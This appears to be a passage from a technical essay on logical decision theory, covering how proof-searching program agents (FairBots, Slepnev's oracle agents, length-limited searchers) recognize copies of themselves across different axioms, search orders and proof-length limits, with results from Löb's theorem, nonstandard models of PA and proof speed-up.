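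An agent may also be unable to tell which theory its opponent uses. Salehi (2014), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Phenomenon*, proves a version of Rice's theorem for theories. Given a program that lists a theory's axioms, no general method can decide any property that depends only on the theory's theorems, unless all theories have the property or none do. It is therefore undecidable whether a theory is consistent, contains PA or has exactly the theorems of PA.

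To see why, take the property of having exactly PA's theorems. For any theory T, write a program that lists the axioms of PA while checking the proofs of T. Whenever it finds a proof of a contradiction, it lists 0 = 1 instead of the next axiom. If T is consistent, the resulting theory is PA. Otherwise it is inconsistent and proves everything. A method that recognized PA from such lists would therefore decide whether any given theory is consistent, and no method can do that.

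The theorem does not extend to theories with finitely many axioms. Igor Carboni Oliveira and Walter Carnielli published a proof for that case in 2008 but had to correct it a year later. Salehi's counterexample uses a fixed theory for which a program can decide what is provable. The program can also decide whether this theory proves everything that a given finite theory does, because it only has to test the finite theory's axioms.

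FairBots can often cooperate even if neither can identify the other's theory. Suppose G takes its axioms from the list just described, with ZFC as T. PA can't prove that the listed theory is PA, since that would require proving that ZFC is consistent. But PA does prove that the listed theory contains PA, because the listed theory either is PA or proves everything. PA can therefore serve as the shared core, and G cooperates with an ordinary PA FairBot.

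Agents can sometimes cooperate even if a list of axioms might omit some. Let G list the axioms of PA and stop for good if it ever finds a contradiction in ZFC. PA cannot prove that this list is complete. However, Löb's theorem already holds for a theory with finitely many of PA's axioms, and a finite calculation verifies that G lists each of these axioms, so this theory can be the core.

In 1960, Solomon Feferman described a list of axioms for which no such core is available. The list keeps an axiom of PA only if that axiom and all earlier ones are consistent with each other. Since PA is consistent, every axiom stays on the list. PA can prove this for each axiom separately, because it proves that any particular finite set of its axioms is consistent. PA also proves that the listed theory as a whole is consistent, since the list would end before any contradiction arose. So PA proves that its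 own axioms are consistent when they are described in Feferman's way.

This does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to theories whose axioms a program can list. Feferman's test requires knowing that a search for a contradiction will never succeed. An ordinary program can't establish this in general, but an agent with a halting oracle can, so it could use Feferman's list.

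If two FairBots did so, the last line of the Löbian proof would fail, just as it does for Rosser provers. They also could not rely on a small core of axioms, because that core would have to prove that its own axioms stay on the list, and therefore that they are consistent. Payor's lemma does hold for Feferman's description, which has the two properties the lemma requires. But agents that relied on the lemma would again cooperate with DefectBot, because PA proves that the listed theory never proves what PA refutes.

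## Can an agent that compares outcomes recognize a twin with other axioms or another search order?

A FairBot that uses PA and one that uses ZFC cooperate with each other because each only needs a proof that the other cooperates. Slepnev's oracle agent has to find a payoff for each of its actions, and because of its chicken rule, a sound theory never proves which action it will take. This makes it much less tolerant of differences. If its twin uses stronger axioms, or applies the chicken rule to the two actions in a different order, the agent can't prove that the two act alike.

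### A twin that uses ZFC

Let A be the oracle agent using PA, and let B be the same program with ZFC in place of PA. They play the twin game, in which a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Assume that ZFC is sound, which implies that PA is too. Suppose, for contradiction, that PA proves A() = B().

1. PA then proves the usual two moral arguments, A() = C → U() = 2 and A() = D → U() = 1.
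2. ZFC proves that A cooperates. It can check the two PA-proofs from step 1, and because it proves that PA is sound, it can carry out the earlier argument that A gets past its chicken rule, finds only the payoffs 2 and 1, and cooperates.
3. ZFC proves that B cooperates, because it proves everything PA proves, including A() = B().
4. B defects. ZFC proves B() = C, so it proves B() ≠ D. Being consistent, it does not prove B() ≠ C. B's chicken rule therefore makes it defect.
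5. ZFC has now proved the false statement that B cooperates, which a sound theory can't do.

So PA does not prove A() = B(). Step 2 requires PA to be sound for statements about programs with an oracle. It is, because a formula of arithmetic can express what such a program returns, as *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains.

If B also used PA, the argument would fail at step 2, because PA can't prove its own soundness. The problem comes from B's extra axioms, which let B's theory prove what A does. If B were provably tied to A, B's theory would also prove what B does.

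### Testing the actions in a different order

Now suppose both agents use PA, but A's chicken rule tests cooperation first and B's tests defection first. This difference seems harmless. A reader of Slepnev's post asked what the agent would return if its theory refuted both actions, and was told that the order of the tests doesn't matter because only an unsound theory could refute both. Nisan, whose agent treats the two actions differently, also checked that twins of this kind still reach the better joint outcome when the game swaps the roles of C and D.

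In 2013 a LessWrong user named Karl showed that search order matters if the two players use different orders. Each agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but when they play each other, at least one breaks down. Karl proved this by considering what the agents would do if PA were inconsistent. PA is consistent but can't prove it, so it can't prove anything about the agents that would be false in that case.

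A model of PA is a collection of objects, with operations called addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms of PA are true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model. Nonstandard models, which Thoralf Skolem first constructed in 1934, contain the ordinary numbers plus elements larger than all of them. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves exactly the statements that are true in every model of PA. So a single model in which A() = B() is false shows that PA does not prove A() = B().

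Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent theory, so that theory has a model. Yan Sheng's *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) describes such a model. One element of the model satisfies the formula "n is the code number of a PA-proof of 0 = 1". This element can't be an ordinary number, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it is not such a code. It codes a "proof" of nonstandard length, which is not a real proof. But □s only requires that some element of the model codes a proof of s, and a proof of anything follows from a proof of 0 = 1. So □s is true in this model for every s.

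In this model, A first checks whether PA proves A() ≠ C, finds that it does, and cooperates. B first checks whether PA proves B() ≠ D, finds that it does, and defects. A() = B() is therefore false there, so PA does not prove it.

The model also limits which payoffs the agents can find. A cooperates in the model and gets 0, so PA can't prove that cooperating gives A any other payoff. B defects in it and gets 3, so 3 is the only payoff B could find for defecting.

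B therefore breaks down. If B found a payoff for each action, it would defect, because cooperating yields at most 2. Since PA is sound, B would get 3, so A would have to cooperate. But A never cooperates, because it can find only 0 for cooperating, and defecting yields at least 1. So B fails to find one of the payoffs. A breaks down too. If A chose an action, PA would have correctly proved that the game returns a particular payoff, but the game returns nothing when B breaks down.

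Slepnev proved that if the chicken rule applies to the first action one player tests, it applies for every player. But if the players test the actions in different orders, they don't take the same action.

### What happens to the ZFC twin?

A second nonstandard model shows what A does when it plays the twin that uses ZFC. In this model, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Such a model exists if PA+1 is consistent, because PA+1 then can't prove its own consistency.

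Suppose both players test cooperation first. In the first model, PA is inconsistent, so ZFC is too, and both players cooperate. In the second model, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. It therefore proves that A's first test succeeds and A cooperates, so it proves A() ≠ D. Because PA is consistent, it does not also prove A() ≠ C, and A's chicken rule makes A defect. ZFC is inconsistent in this model because it proves that PA is consistent and also proves everything PA proves, including that PA is inconsistent. So B cooperates.

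| Model | A (uses PA, tests C first) | Twin using ZFC, tests C first | Twin using PA, tests D first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | C | C | D |
| PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent | D | C | C |

Against the ZFC twin, the only payoff A can find for cooperating is therefore 2, and the only one it can find for defecting is 3. If A found both, it would defect. ZFC would prove this, and would also prove that A gets 3 and hence that B cooperates. B's chicken rule would then make B defect, so ZFC would again have proved something false. A therefore fails to find one of the payoffs and breaks down, and so does B. Both get nothing, although they would get 2 each if they used the same axioms.

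PA can fail to prove the connection even when the twin uses a theory weaker than ZFC. A twin that uses PA+1 acts the same way in both models, because PA+1 is inconsistent in the second one.

If two agents had the same axioms and search order, the entries in each row would match. Nisan goes through these cases to prove that exact twins act alike. If PA is inconsistent, or if PA is consistent and PA+1 is not, the chicken rule makes both players take the same action. Nisan then shows that they also act alike if PA+1 is consistent.

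The two models also determine the outcome of a match that Slepnev and a reader left open in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A's opponent there cooperates if and only if PA proves that the two players act alike. Slepnev argued that A would break down and the opponent would defect. He withdrew the argument when the reader found a mistake in it, but his conclusion was right. In the second model, PA proves that both players cooperate, so the opponent cooperates, while A defects. Since the players act differently in this model, PA can't prove that they act alike, and the opponent really defects. The only payoffs A can find are again 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If it found both, it would defect and get 3, which is impossible against a defector, so it must miss at least one and break down. The first model leads to the same result if A tests defection first.

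### Attempts to repair the chicken rule

In the discussion of Karl's post, Wei Dai suggested an agent without a chicken rule. It would look for proofs that an action leads to a payoff of *at least* u, and take the action with the highest u. This requires a stronger oracle, one that can give the final answer of a calculation that may revise its answer repeatedly without indicating which answer is final.

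Karl replied that this agent always breaks down. Suppose PA proved that the agent breaks down. PA would then prove that the agent takes no action, and so prove that every action leads to a payoff of at least u, for every u. There would be no highest u, so the agent would break down. PA can prove this whole implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent breaks down.

Wei Dai then proposed a chicken rule in which the agent lists the theorems of PA, instead of going through the actions one at a time, and takes action a as soon as it finds the theorem A() ≠ a. But two such agents might list the theorems in different orders. Karl answered that they can still cooperate if PA proves that the first theorem of this kind on each list rules out the same action. Otherwise, the two agents act differently in some model. Karl added that no redesign of the rule can avoid the underlying difficulty,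 because there will always be a model in which everything is provable, and PA can't prove anything about the agent that is false in that model.

Programmers could agree to test actions in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. This would solve Karl's problem for agents that follow the convention and use the same names for the actions, but not for agents whose designers never heard of it.

Slepnev asked in response whether the agent should cooperate with a version of itself that has an "innocent-looking modification" when it can't prove that it won't be exploited. One could design families of agents that cooperate with one another. But Slepnev described updateless decision theory as essentially a theory for a single player that looks for perfect logical counterparts of itself in the world, and thought that games between different agents probably required a big new insight.

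### An agent misled without a twin

Nonstandard models can also affect an agent that plays alone. Benja Fallenstein described a game with two actions. Action 2 always leads to a middling outcome. Action 1 leads to the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and to the best outcome otherwise. A program that simply takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because PA does not prove the false statement that the program does not take action 1.

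Fallenstein's agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. This search has much the same effect as a chicken rule, though the agent has no separate rule of that kind. If PA refuted an action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would take an action that PA had refuted.

This agent takes action 2. Fallenstein used Löb's theorem to show that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not." The agent therefore takes action 1 only in models where PA is inconsistent, and in all of those it gets the worst outcome. So PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, and the agent settles for the middling one.

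In Karl's game the agents at least fail to find a payoff, which is a sign that their theory is too weak. The same happens in another game Fallenstein mentions, which rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. An agent that uses PA finds no outcome for either action and falls back on a default. In Fallenstein's main example, the agent finds exactly one outcome for each action, so nothing seems to be wrong. Stronger axioms would not remove the problem in general, because one can write an analogous game for any particular stronger theory.

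### Agents that know their own search order

Reordering the chicken tests changes only what an agent would do if PA proved a falsehood, but in an agent without a chicken rule, the search order can change what the agent actually does.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies oracle agents that use PA and have no chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one that PA proves the action leads to. The order is part of the agent's program, so PA can prove statements about it.

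Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10. For taking $5 it tries the payoff 5 first, and for taking $10 it tries 0 first. If PA proved that the agent does not take $10, PA would also prove the vacuous conditional "if it takes $10, it gets 0". The agent would find this conditional first, compare 0 with 5 and take $5. PA can prove that this reasoning holds, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take $10, and the agent takes $5. If the agent had tried 10 first for taking $10, it would have taken $10. Two agents with the same axioms and the same oracle therefore act differently if they try the payoffs in different orders.

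Benson-Tilsen proved that for each action, the agent ends up with either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list, so the rest of the list makes no difference. The result assumes that the payoff depends only on the agent's action and that PA can prove each action's true payoff. Anyone who knows the true payoffs and the first entries can predict the agent's choice in a single pass through the actions.

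If one knows just the possible actions and payoffs, the only order that guarantees the best result is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action. If PA refuted any actions, they would then get the highest payoff, and the agent would take one of them. This order therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that agents of this kind need some version of that rule.

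Benson-Tilsen was not entirely happy with this result, because the agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. Trying the highest payoff first does not solve Karl's problem either. In the model where PA is inconsistent, every action gets the highest payoff, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Two agents that break ties differently would act differently in this model, so PA could not prove that they act the same.

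*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that a proof supplied by another program can also mislead an agent. The agent in the example takes an action if the other program gives it a valid proof that the action is best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The other program searches for a proof of the statement X, "action 1 yields 5, and if the agent does anything else it gets at most 5". If X has a proof, the agent receives it and takes action 1, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X does have a proof, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10. The post warns that one could build such a search by accident. If the world program runs a long calculation before it returns 10, the natural proof that this option is better gets longer, while the misleading proof stays about the same length. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find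 the misleading one first.

### Stronger axioms against more computing power

The ZFC twin can prove facts about A that A can't prove about the twin. In another well-known problem, called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has more computing power than the predictor. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the other $1,000 behind. The agent can work out what the predictor will do. Whatever the prediction is, taking both boxes brings in another $1,000, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent's extra computing power seems to have cost it $1,000,000.

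Patrick LaVictoire separated computing power from the strength of the axioms. One party can search all proofs in PA, however long. The other, whose program we call X, can search only proofs up to some large length N, but in the stronger system ZFC. Whichever role each party plays, ZFC has a short proof of a useful fact, that X makes a given choice if and only if PA proves that it does. X's search ends after a limited number of steps, so PA can trace the finished run and prove what X chooses. Conversely, ZFC proves that PA is sound, so whatever PA proves about X's choice is true.

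In the first case, the predictor searches all of PA, and the agent searches ZFC up to length N. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, and so on down. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. ZFC proves that the prediction will match whatever the agent does, so it proves that taking only the closed box leads to $1,000,000. It can't prove that any action leads to $1,001,000, because the agent would then take that action, and the proof would be wrong. The agent therefore takes only the closed box. Its search is finite, so PA proves that it does this, and the predictor fills the box.

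The second case reverses the roles, so the agent searches all of PA and the predictor searches ZFC up to length N. Because the predictor's run finishes, PA can prove whether the closed box is full. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,000, and the agent finds no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes either way. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

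| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC, up to length N | all of PA |
| Predictor searches | all of PA | ZFC, up to length N |
| What the agent's theory proves about the prediction | It will match the agent's choice | Whether the box is full |
| Agent takes | one box | both boxes |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The limit N isn't essential. LaVictoire also wrote up a version without it, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. In this version, the party with more computing power uses PA plus every true Π⁰₁ statement as its axioms. No program can list these axioms, so this party needs a stronger oracle than a halting oracle. The other party has an ordinary halting oracle and searches all ZFC proofs. ZFC proves that the first party's axioms are sound, and both cases have the same outcomes as before.

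One reader remarked that in the second case, the agent's theory can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so taking both boxes might be defensible. The reader was still troubled that PA proves that taking one box leads to $0 without also proving that it leads to $1,000,000.

The successful agent can prove how the prediction depends on its choice without first proving what the prediction is, and a player in the twin game needs to do the same. Nesov (2012) writes in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the agent's own action should stay unprovable while conditionals such as "if A cooperates, B cooperates" stay provable. Nesov suggested something like the chicken rule to keep the prediction unprovable too. The predictor would try to prove that the agent takes one box, and predict two boxes if it failed. The agent would first search for a limited number of steps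 for a proof that the predictor expects one box, and take both boxes if it found one. Finding such a proof would lead to a contradiction, because the predictor expects one box only when it has proved that the agent takes one.

Wei Dai objected that if the predictor expects one box, its finished run provides a proof of this, which a powerful agent should find. Nesov replied that the agent would decide before searching that far, because it would find a short proof of how the prediction depends on its choice. Wei Dai also asked how an agent could know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov tentatively answered that it should treat as many events this way as possible, as long as it could still prove how they depend on its action, and suggested that this might be what it means to control an event. Nesov left open the problem of proving that the agent and the predictor would both settle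 on one box.

### An agent its own theory cannot understand

In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov first welcomed the chicken rule as a general way to describe what would happen if the agent acted differently. A sound T refutes none of the agent's actions, so adding "the agent takes action a" to T gives a consistent theory of the consequences for any action a. Nesov then found the construction less interesting, because one could get the same result more easily by replacing A with an equivalent program that T can't prove equivalent to A, although a stronger theory can.

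For example, let A return C. Let A\* ask a halting oracle whether T is consistent, and return C if it is and D if it isn't. If T is sound, A\* cooperates as A does, and T with the added axiom "T is consistent" proves that it does. But T itself proves neither A\*() = C nor A\*() = D.

If both players in the twin game are A, T can't be used to find out what defecting would have been worth, because T proves that A cooperates and therefore proves every conditional that begins "if A defects". If both players are A\* instead, T proves that cooperating leads to 2 and defecting leads to 1, and it proves no other payoff for either action, even without a chicken rule.

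Suppose that only one player is replaced. T proves that the other player, still A, cooperates, and therefore that A\* gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so defecting looks better. A\* and A take the same action, but T no longer proves that they do. The replacement helps only if one finds every place where the world program contains A, including places where A is written differently, and changes them all in the same way. Nesov objected that anyone who could do this would already have solved the problem, since the agent's proof search was meant to discover where the agent occurs in the world and how the world depends on it.

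Nesov wondered whether A could instead decide to make itself incomprehensible to its own theory, so that nobody would have to find A's copies and edit them from outside. Nesov thought this might still be possible, but that it would amount to explaining free will by an unexplained act of free will.

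## How do limits on proof length affect which copies an agent recognizes?

An agent with an oracle finds every proof that exists, but an agent that someone could run has to stop searching at some point and act, possibly before it finds the proof it needs.

Nesov therefore distinguished what is true, what the agent's theory proves, and what the agent itself proves before it must act. The cutoff on the agent's search could be a maximum number of proof steps, a deadline, or a rule that ends the search once the agent has proved a statement of a certain kind. If two ordinary programs halt and take no input, any true equality between their outputs is provable, because their finished runs yield a proof, so the cutoff is the only reason such an agent could fail to recognize that its twin acts the same way.

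The cutoff also keeps the agent from finding some misleading proofs. If the agent takes action 2, PA proves A() = 2 and therefore every conditional that starts with "if A() = 1", including ones that give action 1 an enormous payoff. If the agent found a proof of one of those before the cutoff, it would take action 1, and PA would prove both A() = 1 and A() = 2. So if PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof in time.

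### Why not just run the copy?

An agent can't learn what a copy returns by running it if the copy is as slow as the agent. Suppose agent A and its copy B must each run the other to the end before doing something else. Each would have to take longer than the other, which is impossible, so neither program ever halts.

B, a rewritten copy of A, might be fast enough for A to run, but knowing B's action would only lead A to defect. A needs to learn that B's action equals its own before it learns which action that is.

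A forum post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, proposed splitting an agent into a simulator, a correlator and an executive. (CDT is causal decision theory, and ADT is ambient decision theory, a relative of UDT.) The simulator runs a given program for up to L steps and reports the result if there is one. The correlator looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, that two programs return the same thing. The executive divides time between the other two and tries to assemble moral arguments.

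The simulator and the correlator can use each other's results. Once the simulator finds that A() = x, the correlator can replace A() with x wherever it occurs. Once the correlator proves that A() = B(), the simulator can evaluate a line that tests whether A() equals B() without running either program.

An agent that has only the simulator behaves like a causal decision theorist. It runs whatever parts of the world program it can finish and treats the other outputs as unknowns, with probabilities that don't depend on its choice. Its copies are always among the unknowns, however large L is, so it defects against its twin. But if the world program calls the same function twice, even this agent knows that it controls both calls. The defection result therefore requires the twin to be a function with a different name, though its code can be the same.

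The post expresses the hope that a full agent would also do well when a weaker predictor runs nearly the same code. If the agent starts with small limits and raises them gradually, it should prove that the prediction matches its choice before it has time to simulate the predictor.

The author also suggested that running programs and comparing source code might be enough to prove every such correlation. Slepnev objected with an example in which f and g are programs that are too slow to run. The sums f() + g() and g() + f() are equal, but the agent can't evaluate either one, and their source code differs. A theorem prover would prove them equal by using the commutativity of addition.

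The author replied with a derivation of that fact. It defines addition as repeatedly adding 1, then rewrites m + n and n + m until both have the same definition. Slepnev pointed out that one still has to apply the general law to f() and g(), and the author conceded that the method would have to work on arbitrary code, not just the code in the world program. The derivation also uses mathematical induction: it treats two functions as equal if they start at the same value and follow the same rule from each number to the next. A correlator that can carry out such derivations and apply them to arbitrary code is already a theorem prover.

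### The cost of proving that a search finds nothing

To see that ConsistencyCopy acts as A does on input n, an agent has to establish that ConsistencyCopy's search through the PA-proofs with fewer than n symbols finds no contradiction. A proof can establish this with much less work than running the search.

Running the search takes time exponential in n. If proofs use an alphabet of 20 symbols and n is 1,000, there are roughly 10¹³⁰⁰ strings to check. But Pudlak (1998) shows in *The Lengths of Proofs* that PA has a proof that the search finds nothing, and that the length of this proof is only polynomial in n. If the polynomial were n³, the proof would have a billion symbols.

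The short proof uses a definition of truth instead of examining the strings one by one. No formula defines truth for all of arithmetic, but for each number d, some formula defines it for statements whose logical symbols are nested at most d deep. A proof with fewer than n symbols contains only statements nested less than n deep. PA can prove that axioms of this depth are true and that the rules of proof lead from true statements to true ones. Every line of such a proof is therefore true, so no line is 0 = 1.

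The proof can't be much shorter than this. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work, and Pudlak showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Their argument adapts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, using a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof of at most n symbols". Apart from a small correction, the same bound holds for a proof that ConsistencyCopy acts as A does on input n, because PA can derive in a few lines that if the two act alike, the search found no contradiction. So for any limit on proof length, an agent that uses PA fails to recognize ConsistencyCopy once n is large enough.

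The bound gives another reason why PA has no single proof covering every input. Such a proof would yield a proof for each particular n by adding about log n symbols to write n down. For large n, that proof would be shorter than the n^ε symbols the bound requires.

Even if a short proof exists, the agent has to find it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that searching through strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Searching this way for a billion-symbol proof takes far more work than ConsistencyCopy's search through strings of fewer than 1,000 symbols. The polynomial bound helps only an agent that can narrow its search.

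### How stronger axioms shorten proofs

PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so a proof in PA+1 only has to apply this axiom to the number n. The proof is about log n long, so even an alphabetical search finds it in time polynomial in n.

| What the agent must establish | By running the search | Shortest proof in PA | Shortest proof in PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistencyCopy acts as A does on input n | time exponential in n | at least about n^ε, at most polynomial in n | at most a multiple of log n |
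| ConsistencyCopy acts as A does on every input | impossible | none | one proof of fixed length |

This is an example of proof speed-up. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of PA has a proof of length m in the stronger theory but no proof of length f(m) or less in PA. Buss recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936 but never gave a proof. Andrzej Mostowski proved it for length in symbols in 1952, as did Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971. Gödel had measured length in steps, and Buss gave the first publicly known proof for that measure in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

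Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument works for any new axiom α that PA does not already prove:

1. Suppose a computable function f did limit how much longer PA-proofs can be than proofs that use α.
2. Take any statement s. With α as an axiom, "α or s" follows at once, so its proof is about as long as the statement itself.
3. If PA proves "α or s", it therefore has a proof no longer than a bound that one can compute from s.
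4. PA proves "α or s" exactly if PA with the added axiom "not α" proves s. By checking all proofs up to the bound, one could decide whether that theory proves s.
5. No program can decide this for every s, so there is no such f.

The argument also applies to false axioms. Adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA shortens the proofs of some true theorems beyond any computable bound, but the agent would then prove falsehoods too.

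Pudlak gives explicit examples by making n the output of a fast-growing function. Suppose the twin game calls A and ConsistencyCopy with the input 10^(10^100). This number takes only a few symbols to write, so PA+1 has a short proof that the two act alike. PA can prove this too, but any PA proof has length at least about the input raised to the power ε.

Let s be the statement that the two programs act alike on this input. PA has a short proof that this enormous proof of s exists, because either PA is inconsistent and proves everything, or it is consistent and one can verify s by checking finitely many strings. So an agent that uses PA could quickly prove □s. But it could not quickly get from □s to s, because if □s → s also had a short proof, s would have one.

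The agent's task may be harder if the copy searches for contradictions in a theory stronger than the agent's. Pudlak conjectured that PA has no polynomial-length proofs that such a search in PA+1 finds no contradiction. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) explains that proving this conjecture would prove P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

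They found that PA does have polynomial-length proofs for a weaker axiom, which states that PA is consistent if one lists its axioms extremely slowly, with ever longer waits before the more complex induction axioms. PA can't prove even this slow version of its consistency, but it has polynomial-length proofs that no contradiction with at most n symbols follows from PA together with this axiom. If a copy searches this stronger theory, an agent that uses PA can therefore have a fairly short proof for each of the copy's inputs.

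### FairBots with limited searches

FairBot_k searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cooperates with a copy of itself if k is large enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what FairBot_k does against itself, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect, usually because each program seems to need a proof about the other's search, and so on without end.

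Without a length limit, this follows from Löb's theorem. Critch proved a version of the theorem for length-limited proof searches. Let □ₘs mean that s has a proof of at most m characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be an increasing computable function. Suppose the theory proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) holds for every k above some number. Then the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

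The theorem has two further conditions:

- **The proof system.** It must be able to express computable functions, use abbreviations, and represent proofs as objects. In the simpler version that Critch and colleagues use, the cost of expanding and checking a proof is proportional to its length.
- **The limit f(k).** For large k, it must exceed a certain multiple of log k. The agent needs about log k characters just to write k down. If checking proofs costs more, f must grow faster.

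For FairBot_k, p(k) is the statement that it cooperates with itself, and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The theory can prove this implication from the program's text, and the theorem then gives p(k) for all large k.

The theorem doesn't give the threshold, and Critch and colleagues list working out the necessary proof lengths as an open problem. They also consider a program that defects only if it proves that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, the program cooperates with DefectBot because the proof doesn't fit. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is easily enough for the proof.

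Two FairBots with different limits also cooperate if both limits are large enough. However, the text of FairBot_n contains the number n, so if n is vastly larger than m, FairBot_m's opponent's program won't fit in a proof of m characters. Critch therefore gives each agent extra proof length that depends on the length of its opponent's program. If this allowance grows fast enough, any two such agents cooperate when both limits are above a single threshold. The same is true of any agents that provably cooperate when they find a proof within their limits that the other cooperates. Programs with different limits are generally not copies, since one with a higher limit cooperates with some opponents whose cooperation takes longer to prove.

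Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against a program with identical text, the two halves of this sentence are the same statement, so the proof is trivial. Against FairBot_k, the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that both programs cooperate when k is large.

It is less clear what happens when an agent must prove that another agent's search fails. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved, and Critch and colleagues ask whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. To show that its opponent defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot may have to prove that the opponent's search for a proof of a false statement finds nothing. PA can prove this for any fixed search length, but the proofs get longer as that length increases. The proofs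 in PA+1 are much shorter.

### Which failures disappear with more time?

An agent that uses PA can recognize ConsistencyCopy with a fixed input of 1,000 as a copy once its limit on proof length is high enough. The proof concerns only the search that ConsistencyCopy adds, so it barely gets longer when A's own search does.

A copy can also keep pace with the agent's limit. Let A_k cooperate if and only if it finds a PA-proof of at most k symbols that it acts as B_k does, where B_k is this program:

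```
def B_k():
    go through all PA-proofs with at most k symbols
    if one of them proves A_k() = B_k(): return the action that A_k() does not return
    else: return A_k()
```

If PA had a proof of at most k symbols that A_k and B_k act alike, B_k would find it and act differently from A_k. Both programs halt, so PA would also prove that their actions differ, which would make it inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and both programs defect and get 1 each. PA does prove that they act alike, but only with a proof longer than k symbols.

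Pudlak's upper bound implies that a limit polynomial in k would be enough to find this proof. But if the designer raises A's limit to k′, someone can build B_k′ in the same way, and the new agent will fail to recognize that copy. A high enough limit therefore removes the failure on any particular test, but at every limit there are copies the agent can't recognize because the proofs are too long.

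An agent that must prove that a program matches it on every input may have no proof to find. An agent that uses PA never proves that ConsistencyCopy is equivalent to A, even if it searches forever. More time also doesn't help Slepnev's oracle agents when they test their actions in different orders, because they already search without a limit.

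## How should an agent treat a copy that it cannot prove to be one?

An agent cannot recognize all of its copies, even with stronger axioms or more time. At some point it must act towards a program without knowing whether that program is a copy. Decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do then, and even about whether it is a mistake to ignore a copy it cannot recognize.

The programs A_k and B_k act alike, but A_k finds no proof of this within its limit of k symbols, so both defect and get 1. If the designer had written A_k to cooperate without a proof, B_k would have cooperated too, and each would have got 2.

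### Optimal according to a theory

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev defines the best action as the one that the agent's theory proves to be best. Every conditional about an action the agent doesn't take is true, so the agent has to tell good alternatives from bad ones by which conditionals are provable. This works as long as the agent's choice is itself unprovable. On this view, the agent has no special reason to act on the unproved fact that two programs act alike, because many other unproved conditionals about its actions are true and useless.

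In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein treat this kind of agent as a definition of the best choice, so nobody has to be able to run it. They also see an advantage in proof search not needing a separate method for finding copies.

The definition doesn't cover cases where there are no proofs. When a reader suggested counting an unprovable payoff as 0, Slepnev agreed that this could work but was uncomfortable calling the resulting agent optimal. In the match between an agent that uses PA and its ZFC twin, neither finds proofs of the payoffs it needs, so the definition doesn't determine what either should do, although both would gain from cooperating.

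It also fails as a standard for judging other agents. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with three actions, High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. The agent being judged is a program that always takes Low. PA proves that this program doesn't take Med, and therefore that it gets 3 if it takes Med. A procedure that looks for proofs of the highest payoff and tests Med before High will name Med as the program's best action. The procedure doesn't make this mistake when it judges itself, for the reasons Benson-Tilsen found.

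### Running the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares set a different standard in functional decision theory, where two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if both compute it. In their example, two calculators depend on the same sum even if humans built one and aliens built the other. The colors of two pink calculators don't depend on each other in this way, since one would still be pink if the other were green. Levinstein and Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that implementations of the same function have identical results for logical reasons, not causal ones.

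This definition doesn't require a proof. When an agent considers a different choice, it should imagine a change in everything that depends on its decision function, and in nothing else. A_k leaves out B_k, which is a mistake it can't discover within its limit of k symbols. The best argument for calling this a mistake is that an agent taking the connection into account would get a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

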